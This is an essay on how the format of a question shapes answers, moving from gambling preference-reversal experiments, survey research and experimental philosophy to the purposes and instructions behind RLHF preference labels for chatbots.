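Across three experiments, 261 male students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. Some named the lowest price they would sell the bet for, and others the highest price they would pay for it.

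Anyone who prefers the P bet should price it higher. Yet students who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 73% of them did so every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was much rarer.

Acting on such preferences would cost money. Suppose a woman values the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $3.80, but would rather play the P bet. A trader could sell her the $ bet for $6, swap it for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buy the P bet back for $3.80. She would end up with neither bet and $2.20 less than she started with.

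Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people price bets. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards to allow for the chance of losing. If they don't adjust far enough, they price a bet with a $16 prize too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't think this behaviour had to be called irrational. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they reported the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas, who presumably had some practice at judging bets.

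Economists usually assume that people have preferences and that prices and choices both reveal them. David Grether and Charles Plott therefore set out to explain the result away in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed explanations that would leave economic theory intact. For example, the students might not have thought hard because little money was at stake, might have asked too much for the $ bet out of a habit of bargaining, or might have suspected trickery because the experimenters were psychologists. They then ran new experiments designed to rule these explanations out, with real payments for some participants. The reversals persisted, and seemed to be more common among those who were paid.

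Collins and James (2015) note that researchers usually obtain the prices with a procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which is meant to encourage participants to answer honestly. The participant states the lowest price she would accept for the bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. If it is lower, she plays the bet. Overstating her price cannot help her and may hurt her. If the bet is worth $4 to her and she asks for $6, an offer of $5 will leave her playing a bet she would rather have sold.

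A reversal might still result from circular choices rather than from a distortion in pricing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations by also offering people a fixed sum of cash. Suppose the woman who priced the bets at $6 and $3.80 can have $5 instead of either one. If she takes the $5 over the $ bet, her price of $6 was too high. If she prefers the $ bet to the $5, the $5 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet, her choices are circular. They found that the main cause of reversals was overpricing of the $ bet. They argued that people give more weight to information on the same scale as the answer, so asking for a price in dollars makes the dollar prize count for more.

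### Whether practice reveals a preference

Plott later replied with his discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but may need practice, feedback and real stakes to discover them. In his account, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and become more consistent as they learn.

In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and the economist James Cox compared markets with other settings and tested the effects of repetition, feedback and incentives. They made reversals less common, and in some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions. The direction matters because random slips around a stable preference would tend to produce reversals both ways, whereas overpricing of the $ bet produces them mainly one way.

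This is decent evidence that experience can remove the bias, but it doesn't prove that a hidden preference was there all along. Someone who takes part in repeated auctions also learns what other people will pay, and may move towards the going price without learning anything about her own tastes. Even if Plott is right, his reply hardly applies to most surveys or preference labels. The annotator comparing goldfish poems sees each pair once, loses nothing by choosing badly, and never finds out whether she would have enjoyed the other poem more.

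A better defence of her label is that a new preference can express a value she already held. She may have loved rhyme since childhood and applied that taste to two poems she had never seen before. Zaller and Feldman argue similarly that unstable survey answers may rest on real considerations, even if people soon stop thinking of them.

The gambling results are compatible with this too. The students presumably had a lasting preference for a good chance of winning and for a big prize, but had not settled how much of one they would give up for the other. If one bet had offered both a better chance and a bigger prize, their choices and prices should nearly always have agreed. By the same reasoning, an annotator's label should depend less on the method of asking when one reply is better in every way than when one is more accurate and the other is kinder.

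### What there is to measure

If Converse is right, a coin-flipper's answer contains no information about the issue, and asking again won't help. Coin-flippers also pull poll results towards an even split. Suppose 30 people in 100 have firm opinions, 24 of them for a policy and 6 against, and the other 70 split evenly by chance. The poll will show 59% in favour, although 80% of the people with an opinion are in favour. The remedy is to leave the coin-flippers out, but a "don't know" option is a crude way to identify them. Smith found that between a third and a half of the people who gave no clear answer in two of the Michigan surveys did have views on the subject but were ambivalent.

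On Zaller and Feldman's account, the balance of a person's considerations can be measured, but a single answer measures it poorly. If an interviewer could ask the resident about buses many times, each time as if it were the first, she would say "for" about 70% of the time, and that figure would describe her better than any one answer. A poll of many people works in a similar way. When 55% approve of a president, Zaller and Feldman would say that the public's considerations are favourable on balance, not that 55% of people hold a fixed attitude of approval. However, averaging won't remove an error that all the answers share, such as the effect of every questionnaire mentioning taxes just before buses. Zaller has also conceded that his later book on the model understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to express in survey answers.

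If Slovic is right, repeating a question in the same format won't reveal how much the format affects the answer. A person could choose the P bet every time but always put a higher price on the $ bet, so both measures would be perfectly reliable yet imply different preferences. If annotators behaved the same way, a developer who asked them to score replies one at a time and a developer who asked them to choose between two replies could each collect consistent labels but train their models towards different replies. Collecting more labels in the same format wouldn't resolve the difference, so the developers would have to decide which task was closer to the judgement they wanted.

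## The view that respondents answer the question they think was meant

Another possible explanation for odd survey results is that respondents answer sensibly, but to a different question from the one the researcher meant. On this view, people treat a questionnaire as one side of a conversation. They assume the researcher chose every part of it for a reason, including the numbers on a scale and the order of the questions, and use those choices to work out what the researcher wants to know. A change of format can therefore change their answers even if their opinions stay the same.

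Suppose the council's survey asks residents how satisfied they are with the number 12 bus, and then with the city's buses. A resident who hates the number 12 might take the second question to be about the other buses, since she has already rated the 12. If she ticks "satisfied", she is accurately reporting a firm opinion of the other buses, but the analyst will think she is happy with the whole network.

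### Grice's maxims

The account builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 set out four maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, applied them to surveys and psychology experiments:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
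- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear.

Listeners assume that the speaker is trying to follow the maxims, and they interpret what they hear accordingly. If a guest asks for more coffee and the host replies "The shop shuts at nine", the guest gathers that the coffee has run out and that there is still time to buy some. Grice called this kind of unspoken meaning an implicature.

Schwarz argues that respondents rely on these assumptions even more than people do in ordinary conversation, because they can't get a question clarified. A well-trained interviewer will only reply "Whatever it means to you", and someone filling in a paper form has nobody to ask. Researchers also break the maxims in ways they never would in everyday talk, for instance by asking about laws that don't exist. Respondents have no reason to suspect this, so they try to make sense of the question.

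People can guess what an invented issue is about from its name, a party label or the previous question. Schwarz and two colleagues asked German students what they thought of an "educational contribution", without saying what it was. Some students had just estimated the tuition fees at American universities, and others had estimated how much the Swedish government pays its students. The second group was more favourable to the contribution. When the researchers asked what the contribution involved, the students' descriptions also matched the earlier question.

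If respondents use these clues because they trust the questioner, the clues should stop influencing them when they lose that trust. Schwarz cites experiments in which people saw a car accident and then answered questions that contained misleading suggestions. The suggestions distorted their later reports when the questions came from the researcher, but not when they supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. This difference would be hard to explain if people simply absorbed whatever they had last heard.

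### A ladder from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*. In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life and showed them a ladder with eleven numbered rungs. The rungs ran from 0 to 10 for 480 people and from −5 to +5 for the other 552. On both ladders, the bottom rung meant "not at all successful" and the top rung "extremely successful".

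On the first ladder, 34% of people chose a rung from 0 to 5. On the second, only 13% chose one of the matching rungs from −5 to 0. Both figures include the middle rung; without it, the shares were 14% and 4%. When both ladders are scored from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3.

Schwarz and colleagues attribute the gap to an ambiguity in "not at all successful", which can mean having no notable successes or having failed. People take it to mean the first when it labels a 0 and the second when it labels a −5. Someone who has had neither notable successes nor serious failures therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 and in the middle of the scale that starts at −5.

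People might instead dislike giving themselves a negative number. To test this, the researchers asked 101 students to rate either themselves or their parents on an anonymous form, and the numbering affected both kinds of rating about equally. In another experiment, 22 students read a man's answer to a question about how satisfied he was with his health. If he had chosen −4, they guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. If he had chosen 1, the equivalent point on the 0-to-10 scale, they guessed 1.0. Embarrassment can't explain how people interpret someone else's answer. This second experiment was very small, though, and Schwarz and colleagues accept that embarrassment may play some part.

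The effect has also appeared with other subjects. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, which compared 299 telephone interviews with 138 postal questionnaires, found it when people in Mannheim and Heidelberg rated six politicians.

Answer options without negative numbers also give respondents clues about what a question means. Schwarz describes a study that asked people how often they had been "really irritated". Some chose from options running from "several times daily" to "less than once a week", and others from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". When asked for examples, people given the daily options described milder irritations than those given the yearly options. They seem to have reasoned that nobody has a serious row several times a day, so the researcher must mean something milder.

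An annotator could reason the same way about the eight-point scale for comparing chatbot replies. Because the scale has no option for a tie, she might infer that the developer is sure one of the two goldfish poems is better, and look for a difference she would otherwise have ignored.

Schwarz (1993), in *What Respondents Learn from Questionnaires*, concludes that many apparent flaws in survey measurement come from respondents making systematic and thoughtful use of context. But a researcher who wanted to know how many Germans felt they had failed would still get the wrong figure from one of the rating scales, however sensibly respondents had interpreted it.

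### Two questions about one life

Schwarz and his colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with their life as a whole. They varied the order of the questions and the introduction to change the conversational context without changing the questions themselves. Each group had about 50 people.

| What respondents saw | Correlation between the two answers |
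|---|---|
| Life first, then marriage | 0.32 |
| Marriage first, then life | 0.67 |
| Marriage first, then life, after a joint introduction | 0.18 |
| Marriage first, then life "aside from" the relationship | 0.20 |
| Marriage first, then life including the marriage | 0.61 |

Zaller and Feldman's model explains the rise from 0.32 to 0.67. A question about marriage brings marriage to mind, so marriage counts for more in the next answer. But the joint introduction only announced two questions about the respondent's life, one on marriage and one on life in general. Marriage should have been just as much on people's minds, yet the correlation fell to 0.18. Schwarz thinks people who heard the questions as a pair avoided repeating themselves by answering the second as if it asked about the rest of their life.

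The last two rows are good evidence for this because they show what happens when the question spells out each meaning. The joint introduction produced nearly the same correlation as the wording that explicitly left the relationship out. Without such comparisons, Grice's maxims can explain too many different results. When people first answered three specific questions, about leisure, work and marriage, the joint introduction made no difference (0.46 without it and 0.48 with it). Schwarz says that a general question sounds like a request to sum up when it follows several specific ones. That is plausible, but the maxim against repetition could also have explained a fall in the correlation. Here too, he spelled out each meaning for separate groups, and the result matched that of the group he had asked to sum up.

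### Kauppinen's case against surveys

Conversational clues are a particular problem for philosophers who want to know what a word means, because people often avoid saying things that are true. Gilbert Ryle observed that we discuss whether an action was voluntary only when somebody seems to be at fault. "I had lunch voluntarily" sounds odd because it implies that someone suspected otherwise. But the sentence is still true, and a person who refused to say it could still understand the word "voluntary".

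Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argued that surveys can't separate what a concept means from how respondents interpret the question. When philosophers say that "we" wouldn't call something knowledge, he thinks they are making a claim about what competent users of the concept would say if they considered the case carefully in good conditions and responded only to what the word means. He calls these judgements robust intuitions, and thinks surveys collect only surface intuitions.

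Kauppinen finds a problem with testing for each condition. Researchers can't identify competent users by going with the majority, because the majority can be wrong, and a question designed to screen out incompetent users already assumes something about the concept. They also can't tell, without talking to a respondent, whether she has made a mistake by her own standards. To test for the influence of conversational clues, they would have to work out who a respondent ticking a box thinks she is talking to and what she assumes that person believes, because implicatures depend on what speakers know and take for granted. Kauppinen calls this "a baffling task", though he regards it as a practical difficulty and the other two as difficulties of principle.

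For example, people are more likely to call a side effect of a business decision intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman have suggested that this is because calling the harm "not intentional" would sound like excusing the boss who made the decision. Kauppinen doubts that a survey could show whether they are right.

Kauppinen recommends dialogue instead. In a survey by Shaun Nichols, nearly 85% of students said that a psychopath who doesn't care about hurting people really understands that it is wrong. Kauppinen would ask such a student about a friend who says he is convinced that eating meat is wrong but feels no inclination to stop. If the student doubted the friend's conviction, Kauppinen would ask how that fitted with her answer about the psychopath, and in what sense she thought the psychopath "understands". He admits that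 this questioning risks steering her answers. He also thinks philosophers can usually skip the conversation and rely on their own long experience of using the words, a method many experimental philosophers distrust.

### Cullen's reply and the Truetemp case

Cullen (2009), in *Survey-Driven Romanticism*, agreed with Kauppinen that experimental philosophers had wrongly inferred intuitions directly from survey responses. But he thought the conversational context could be understood. The respondent is in a one-sided conversation with the researcher, and survey researchers such as Schwarz had spent two decades studying how such conversations work. If a contextual clue is affecting the answers, an experimenter can change it while keeping the case the same.

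His first target was an order effect that Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, had reported for the Truetemp case. The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised the original case as an objection to the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In the survey version, a falling rock knocks out a man called Charles and rewires his brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. He doesn't know this has happened. One day he correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and respondents rate how far they agree that he knows it.

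Some respondents first read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, is right about half the time, and is right this time. Others first read about Karen, a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas. Average agreement that Charles knows the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.2 among those who read about Dave first, 2.8 among those who read about Charles first, and 2.4 among those who read about Karen first. Swain and colleagues concluded that intuitions about Charles's case are unstable, and that philosophers shouldn't be comfortable using them as evidence.

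Cullen thought the order of the cases had changed how respondents understood the question. Dave obviously doesn't know how the coin will land, so a respondent may wonder why anybody would ask. When she then reads about Charles, she may conclude that the researchers want her to compare the two. Charles has a better claim to knowledge than Dave and a worse one than Karen, and the ratings follow that ranking. This would also explain why Swain and colleagues found no shift in ratings after a less clear-cut case, which offers no obvious contrast.

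To test the idea, Cullen gave Dave's case, followed by Charles's, to people at two cafés in Melbourne. A new introduction said that the researchers were designing a survey that might include one of these two questions, and that respondents should consider each independently. The average rating for Charles was 2.58 among the 26 people who saw this version and 2.50 among 24 people who read about Charles first. Cullen reported that the order effect seemed to disappear, but called the data preliminary.

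The experiment is weak evidence. Judging by the spread of the ratings, a study this size would detect a true difference of 0.4, the gap between 3.2 and 2.8, only about one time in four. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point after Dave to a rise of 0.7. Cullen also had no group who read Dave's case and then Charles's without the new introduction. He relied on Swain and colleagues for evidence that such a group would have given higher ratings, so he can't tell whether his introduction removed an effect or his café customers would never have shown one.

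The second possibility now looks quite likely. In *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, Ziółkowski (2019) tried to reproduce the original effect in one experiment in Polish and two in English. All three failed, although he didn't regard this as decisive. Larger experiments since then have mostly failed too, but one with a yes/no question found that more people said Charles had knowledge after reading about Dave. If the effect isn't real, Swain and colleagues lose their evidence that intuitions are unstable, and Cullen loses his evidence that an introduction can stabilise the answers.

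Even a large, clear result would have left some doubt about the conversational account. Reading about Dave might really make Charles's belief look more like knowledge, and people told to consider the cases independently might then correct for that influence. The marriage study is better evidence for the account because it had a group without the introduction and groups with each meaning spelled out.

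### "Really knows" and "only believes"

Cullen had much more data on the wording of the answer options. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had asked respondents whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Cullen suspected that "really" raised the standard for knowledge and "only" lowered the standard for belief. He therefore compared their wording with a plain choice between "knows" and "does not know":

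| Case | "Really knows" | "Knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the Buick | 29% | 42% |
| Truetemp | 28% | 57% |

The Truetemp percentages come from 70 people who had the first wording and 214 who had the second. Two other cases, about a broken clock and the Emmy awards, also showed clear differences in the same direction. So a philosopher would report that most people agree with Lehrer about Truetemp, or that most disagree, depending on which wording they used.

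Cullen collected these answers on Quibblo, a website where people browse for surveys that interest them. About 72% of participants were of high-school age and 93% were North American. Since they picked their own surveys, the groups may have differed in more than the wording they saw. This is less worrying because Cullen repeated his experiments and got very similar results, and his participants answered the original questions much as Weinberg's had. In the Buick case, 71% chose "only believes", compared with 74% of the original 66 respondents.

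He also made several changes at once, replacing "only believes" with "does not know" and dropping "really" from both the question and the answer. Any of these changes might have caused most of the effect. In particular, "only believes" lets the respondent say something true and positive about Charles, whereas "does not know" may seem harsh about a man who is always right.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which percentage shows what people mean by "know". Kauppinen had claimed that conversational clues affect the answers, and the experiment confirms it. Cullen replied that experiments can separate those effects from the meaning of the word, but he has only partly done so. Even with the more neutral-looking choice between "knows" and "does not know", a respondent may wonder why anybody would ask and adjust her standard accordingly.

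Cullen asked 52 Melbourne undergraduates to explain their answers. Most gave the reason Lehrer had in mind, that Charles has no idea why his belief is right. But one student took Charles's ignorance to show that he does know, because his belief isn't a matter of opinion. Many others answered "only believes" to various cases because, as one put it, "nobody can ever truly KNOW anything". A philosopher who only counted answers would have recorded those students as agreeing with the usual verdict on the case, even though they thought people know almost nothing.

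### Forced choices and agreement scales

Cullen next changed the answer format and kept the question the same. He told respondents that two thousand years ago, everyone had excellent reasons for believing the Earth was flat, and asked whether people back then knew it was flat. Philosophers would say no, because nobody can know something false. Of 361 respondents who had to choose, 86% said "No, they did not know" and 14% said "Yes, they knew". Another 248 answered on a seven-point scale between those two statements, and only 34% chose the "did not know" end.

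The 34% isn't directly comparable with the 86%, because it is the share who chose one option out of seven rather than one out of two. A fair comparison requires dividing the scale into two groups, and the 24% who chose the middle belong to neither. Cullen assigned half of them to each group, which puts 44% in the "knew" group, about three times the forced-choice figure.

He repeated the comparison with the Buick case, using a five-point scale and 498 people. There, 36% chose the middle. His published percentages make it possible to see how much depends on the rule:

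| How the analyst treats the middle | Flat Earth: "knew" | Buick: "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| No middle (forced choice) | 14% | 29% |
| Count it as not knowing | 32% | 22% |
| Leave it out | 43% | 34% |
| Split it equally | 44% | 40% |
| Count it as knowing | 56% | 58% |

The flat-Earth result holds under every rule, since the share who say that people knew more than doubles even under the least favourable one. The Buick result depends on the treatment of middle answers. Leaving them out gives 34% on the scale and 29% on the forced choice, a difference small enough to be chance. Counting them as not knowing reverses the difference. The Buick data show that many people take a middle position when they can, but not that the format changes which side the others take.

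One explanation is that the scale lets people say what they really think, which may be that the concept only half applies. Another, from Cullen, is that the flat-Earth question looks too easy, so a respondent who sees seven options may conclude that the researchers find it complicated and start looking for subtleties. Only 35% of people who had the scale said they were very confident, compared with over half of those who had to choose. But lower confidence fits either explanation, because someone who thinks a concept half applies will also hesitate.

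Cullen says that the scale and the forced choice both have strengths and problems, and that whichever one philosophers choose, "their results will reflect the decision". He warns against treating the scale as the true measure and the forced choice as a distorted one.

### Talking to the respondents

Hansen, Francis and Greening tested Kauppinen's dialogue idea in *Socratic Questionnaires*. A research assistant followed a script to chat online with one participant at a time. Participants judged several cases and explained their answers. The assistant then told them that some people disagreed and asked them to respond. Other participants judged the same cases in an ordinary survey. Across three experiments, with 40, 47 and 50 chats, they found no consistent difference between the formats.

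One case concerned Hugo, whose apartment has white plaster walls painted brown. Hugo says the walls are brown, either while discussing whether a rug would match or when someone wants to know whether the walls are made of a brown plaster that gives off poisonous gas. In both formats, more people called the statement true when the subject was the rug. People were evidently responding to the purpose of the conversation in the story, and talking to the assistant didn't change that.

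The transcripts nevertheless supported the worry that respondents answer a different question from the one asked. In the first experiment, 14 of the 40 participants changed Hugo's story in some way. Several said that what he told the building superintendent was true because he didn't know about the white plaster, although the story says nothing about what he knew. They seem to have judged whether Hugo was being honest rather than whether he was right. In a different case, a participant who was willing to kill a foreman to prevent a nuclear meltdown had imagined him as "a bad person". A survey would have recorded only the participants' final choices and missed these assumptions.

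These results count against the idea that a little discussion would greatly change the totals. They are weaker evidence against Kauppinen's own proposal, because the assistant never pressed anyone on an inconsistency or suggested another reading of the question, and the cases did not include Truetemp or the Buick. With about 50 people per format, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference. However, asking a respondent what she took a question to mean seems to be a good way to find out.

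### When groups answer the same survey differently

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich used the phrases "really knows" and "only believes" to compare Western and East Asian students, and reported that the two groups gave different answers. Other researchers have disputed whether the difference is real. One defence of the method, which would apply to any comparison between groups, is that everyone answers the same survey in the same circumstances. The wording therefore affects both groups in the same way, according to this defence, and any difference between their answers must come from their intuitions.

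Cullen replied that identical wording has identical effects only if both groups read it the same way. Suppose that 60% of people in each group think Bob knows what Jill drives, but the word "really" leads a tenth of those people in one group and half in the other to tick "only believes" instead. Then 54% of the first group and 30% of the second will tick "really knows", although the two groups have the same intuitions about Bob.

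Cullen had some evidence that groups differ in this way. Psychologists have found that Chinese respondents are more attentive to conversational norms than Western ones. Americans are more likely to choose the ends of a scale, and people from more collectivist cultures are more likely to say yes. Weinberg and his colleagues had also compared richer and poorer respondents, and Cullen pointed out that people with less schooling may have more trouble following a convoluted story. Since only a few poorer people took part, a few misreadings could have shifted the results.

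None of this shows that conversational clues caused the reported differences, and Cullen accepts that the groups may really have had different intuitions. Giving both wordings to both groups would test this directly. If the gap between the groups shrank when "really knows" became "knows", the wording caused at least part of it. Cullen changed the wording but didn't compare cultures. His argument also applies when two groups give the same answers, since a difference in how they read the question could hide a real difference in intuition.

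## The view that labels need not report a prior preference

Converse, Achen, Zaller and Schwarz disagree about where a survey answer comes from, but all of them want to learn something about the person who gave it. An exam board gives its essay markers a marking scheme, has them practise on sample essays, and drops anyone whose marks differ too much from the chief examiner's. It isn't trying to learn what the markers privately think of the essays. If a preference label is more like an exam mark than a survey answer, an annotator can do her job well without reporting any preference of her own.

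In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto tries to work out when labels need not report a prior preference. Ghafouri and colleagues fault labels for failing to capture genuine preferences, whereas Coyne first asks what the developer wanted the labels for. In the research literature, labels serve three different purposes, which researchers seldom state and sometimes mix.

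### Extension, evidence and authority

In what Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. An annotator should therefore answer as she thinks the designers would. If the designers look at her label and disagree with it, they have no reason to keep it.

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They chose contractors partly by comparing their answers with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Two earlier projects worked similarly. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues taught annotators the task with about 100 comparisons the researchers made themselves, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according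 to our judgments".

When labels are treated as evidence, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something, even something they had doubted. The label may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Annotators need relevant knowledge to give evidence about facts. Evidence about a community's views can come from annotators who are good judges of what other people think, or from a representative group of annotators, like the respondents in a poll.

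Coyne's example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit" and collected separate data for each. They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter anyone for disagreeing, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

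Coyne also classifies the work of Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind as evidence, because they asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. That classification is debatable, because when a language model applies written principles, Coyne counts the designers' choice of principles as extension and only the application as evidence. The same distinction seems to apply to DeepMind's rules.

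If annotators have authority, they decide the answer. Their labels then give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whereas labels used as evidence give designers a reason to believe something because of what the annotators say. A parliament, for example, can set a speed limit of 70 without anyone claiming that 70 is the true answer. A single annotator has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group might, if they were a random or representative selection of the population and the designers had agreed to accept their decisions, much as a government does when it creates an independent agency.

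The examples of authority are less convincing than the idea. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which models each annotator separately and lets the practitioner choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportions. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues give priority in training to the groups the system has served worst. Both teams take seriously the question of whose judgement should count. But a jury picked by the practitioner is very different from a random draw that binds the designers.

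### One label, several kinds of error

Suppose a user has lost the key to a garden shed and asks a chatbot how to pick the padlock. Reply A declines and suggests a locksmith. Reply B explains how to do it. An annotator records that A is less harmful. Whether she has made a mistake depends on what the label is for:

| Purpose of the label | "A is less harmful" is an error if |
|---|---|
| Extension | the designers would have picked B |
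| Evidence about facts | replies like A really do at least as much harm as replies like B |
| Evidence about community views, from a judge of other people's opinions | most people would pick B |
| Evidence about community views, from one member of a sample | she herself thinks B is less harmful |
| Authority | she misclicked, or her choice can't pass as a reasonable view of harm |

Suppose the developer's instructions classify any help with picking locks as harmful. She thinks this is silly, because people lose their keys and any library has a book on the subject, but she follows the instructions and ticks A. Under extension, she has done what the developer pays her for. She could still be wrong if the designers had never thought about sheds and would have accepted B, since her task is to answer as they would, even when that departs from their written rules.

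If the developer wants evidence about facts, her obedience is a problem, because she has only repeated the designers' opinion and they may mistake that for confirmation. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why many judges can be better than one. If 101 annotators each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 apply the same line from the instructions, the majority is right only when that line is right, and the other 100 labels add nothing. She might reasonably defer to the instructions if she thought they were based on burglary statistics she hadn't seen, but her label would still add nothing to what the designers knew.

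If a labeller was recruited as a member of a sample and gives the designers' opinion instead of her own, she has misreported her view, like a poll respondent who repeats the interviewer's opinion. If she was given the authority to decide, she has let the designers decide and presented the decision as her own.

None of these purposes requires the annotator to have had a view about the two replies before she read them. Members of parliament often make up their minds during a debate, and their votes still count. So if Zaller and Feldman are right that people assemble answers on the spot, that is no objection to giving annotators authority. But the sample and authority readings do require the judgement to be her own. If she picked A but would have picked B had it appeared on the left, it is hard to see why her choice should bind anyone, so the way the question was asked matters here too.

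### How instructions fix what a label means

The wording of some questions makes their purpose clear. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" points to extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" to evidence about the community, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" to authority. "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" could serve any of these three purposes.

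Preference labels can depend heavily on the instructions. When collecting training labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A contractor who compared the padlock replies under both sets of instructions could correctly have preferred B the first time and A the second without changing her mind about anything, but an analyst who saw only the labels would have called her unreliable.

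The reversal also counts against the idea that the training labels extended the designers' judgement, because the labels followed an order of priorities that the designers didn't hold. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request, and they left those decisions for later.

Instructions may also have shaped how the model wrote. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They didn't test this, but if they were right, a user who found the model timid was seeing an effect of the instructions rather than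 a widespread preference for caution.

Coyne complains that most instructions are too vague. OpenAI asked contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could take as a question about company policy, her own opinion or community standards. If annotators interpret it differently, the data become a mixture of answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Schwarz makes the same point about surveys, where people work out for themselves what the researcher must have meant.

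Coyne thinks fragmentation may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but doesn't test this, and the InstructGPT figures don't settle it. Contractors whom OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate, unscreened group, so the screening evidently didn't guarantee more agreement among them.

Instructions matter even more when a language model does the labelling. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, designers write a list of principles and a language model judges which outputs comply. Coyne regards the list as a form of extension, and thinks the model's interpretation of words such as "harmful" draws on how people used them in the training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative picks the principles, so the model extends that group's judgement rather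 than the company's.

### Part survey, part content moderation

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) are much less willing to excuse the method because of the developer's purpose. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selects and instructs raters. They argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system may produce.

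RLHF is supposed to learn people's varied preferences instead of following rules that designers write by hand. But D'Alonzo and colleagues found that raters are told in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and that developers filter out disagreements or collapse them into one answer. The training signal therefore carries what they call "a highly constrained normative stance". Serena Booth, one of the three, had made the point more bluntly in CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy* (2025), a conference report from a research centre at Brown University. She wrote that companies often choose people with agreeable preferences, then tell them what their preferences should mean, until the meaning of human preference is obscured "to the point of being unrecognizable".

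D'Alonzo and colleagues say that current practice falls short of survey standards on construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation. The InstructGPT paper helps show what each involves.

In labelling, construct validity means that the label reflects the concept, according to *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), teaching material for survey researchers. Ouyang and colleagues had trouble getting labels that reflected harm. They had asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the output. Toxic text, for example, could hurt someone in a chat but be useful for training a toxicity filter. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These are easier to answer, but it isn't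 clear that any list of narrow questions would cover the padlock example.

A pollster defines the population before drawing a sample. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the company had picked them partly for their answers, so it is hard to name a population that they represent. To save money, usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, which left no answers to aggregate. Where two contractors would have disagreed, the training data recorded only the view of the one assigned.

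Ouyang and colleagues did rather well at interpretation, meaning what a researcher goes on to claim. They said their contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people their models would affect, and that they weren't claiming to have found the right source of preferences.

### When the purpose removes the problem and when it moves it

If the developer wants annotators to apply the designers' standard to more pairs, much of the critique of surveys does not apply. The annotators do not need to represent a population or give their own opinions. The developer can dismiss annotators who depart from the standard, as an exam board can dismiss a marker who does the same, whereas a pollster who dismissed respondents for disagreeing with her would be rigging the poll. Validity is also easier to check than in most surveys, because the designers can judge a few hundred pairs themselves and compare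 their judgements with the annotators' labels.

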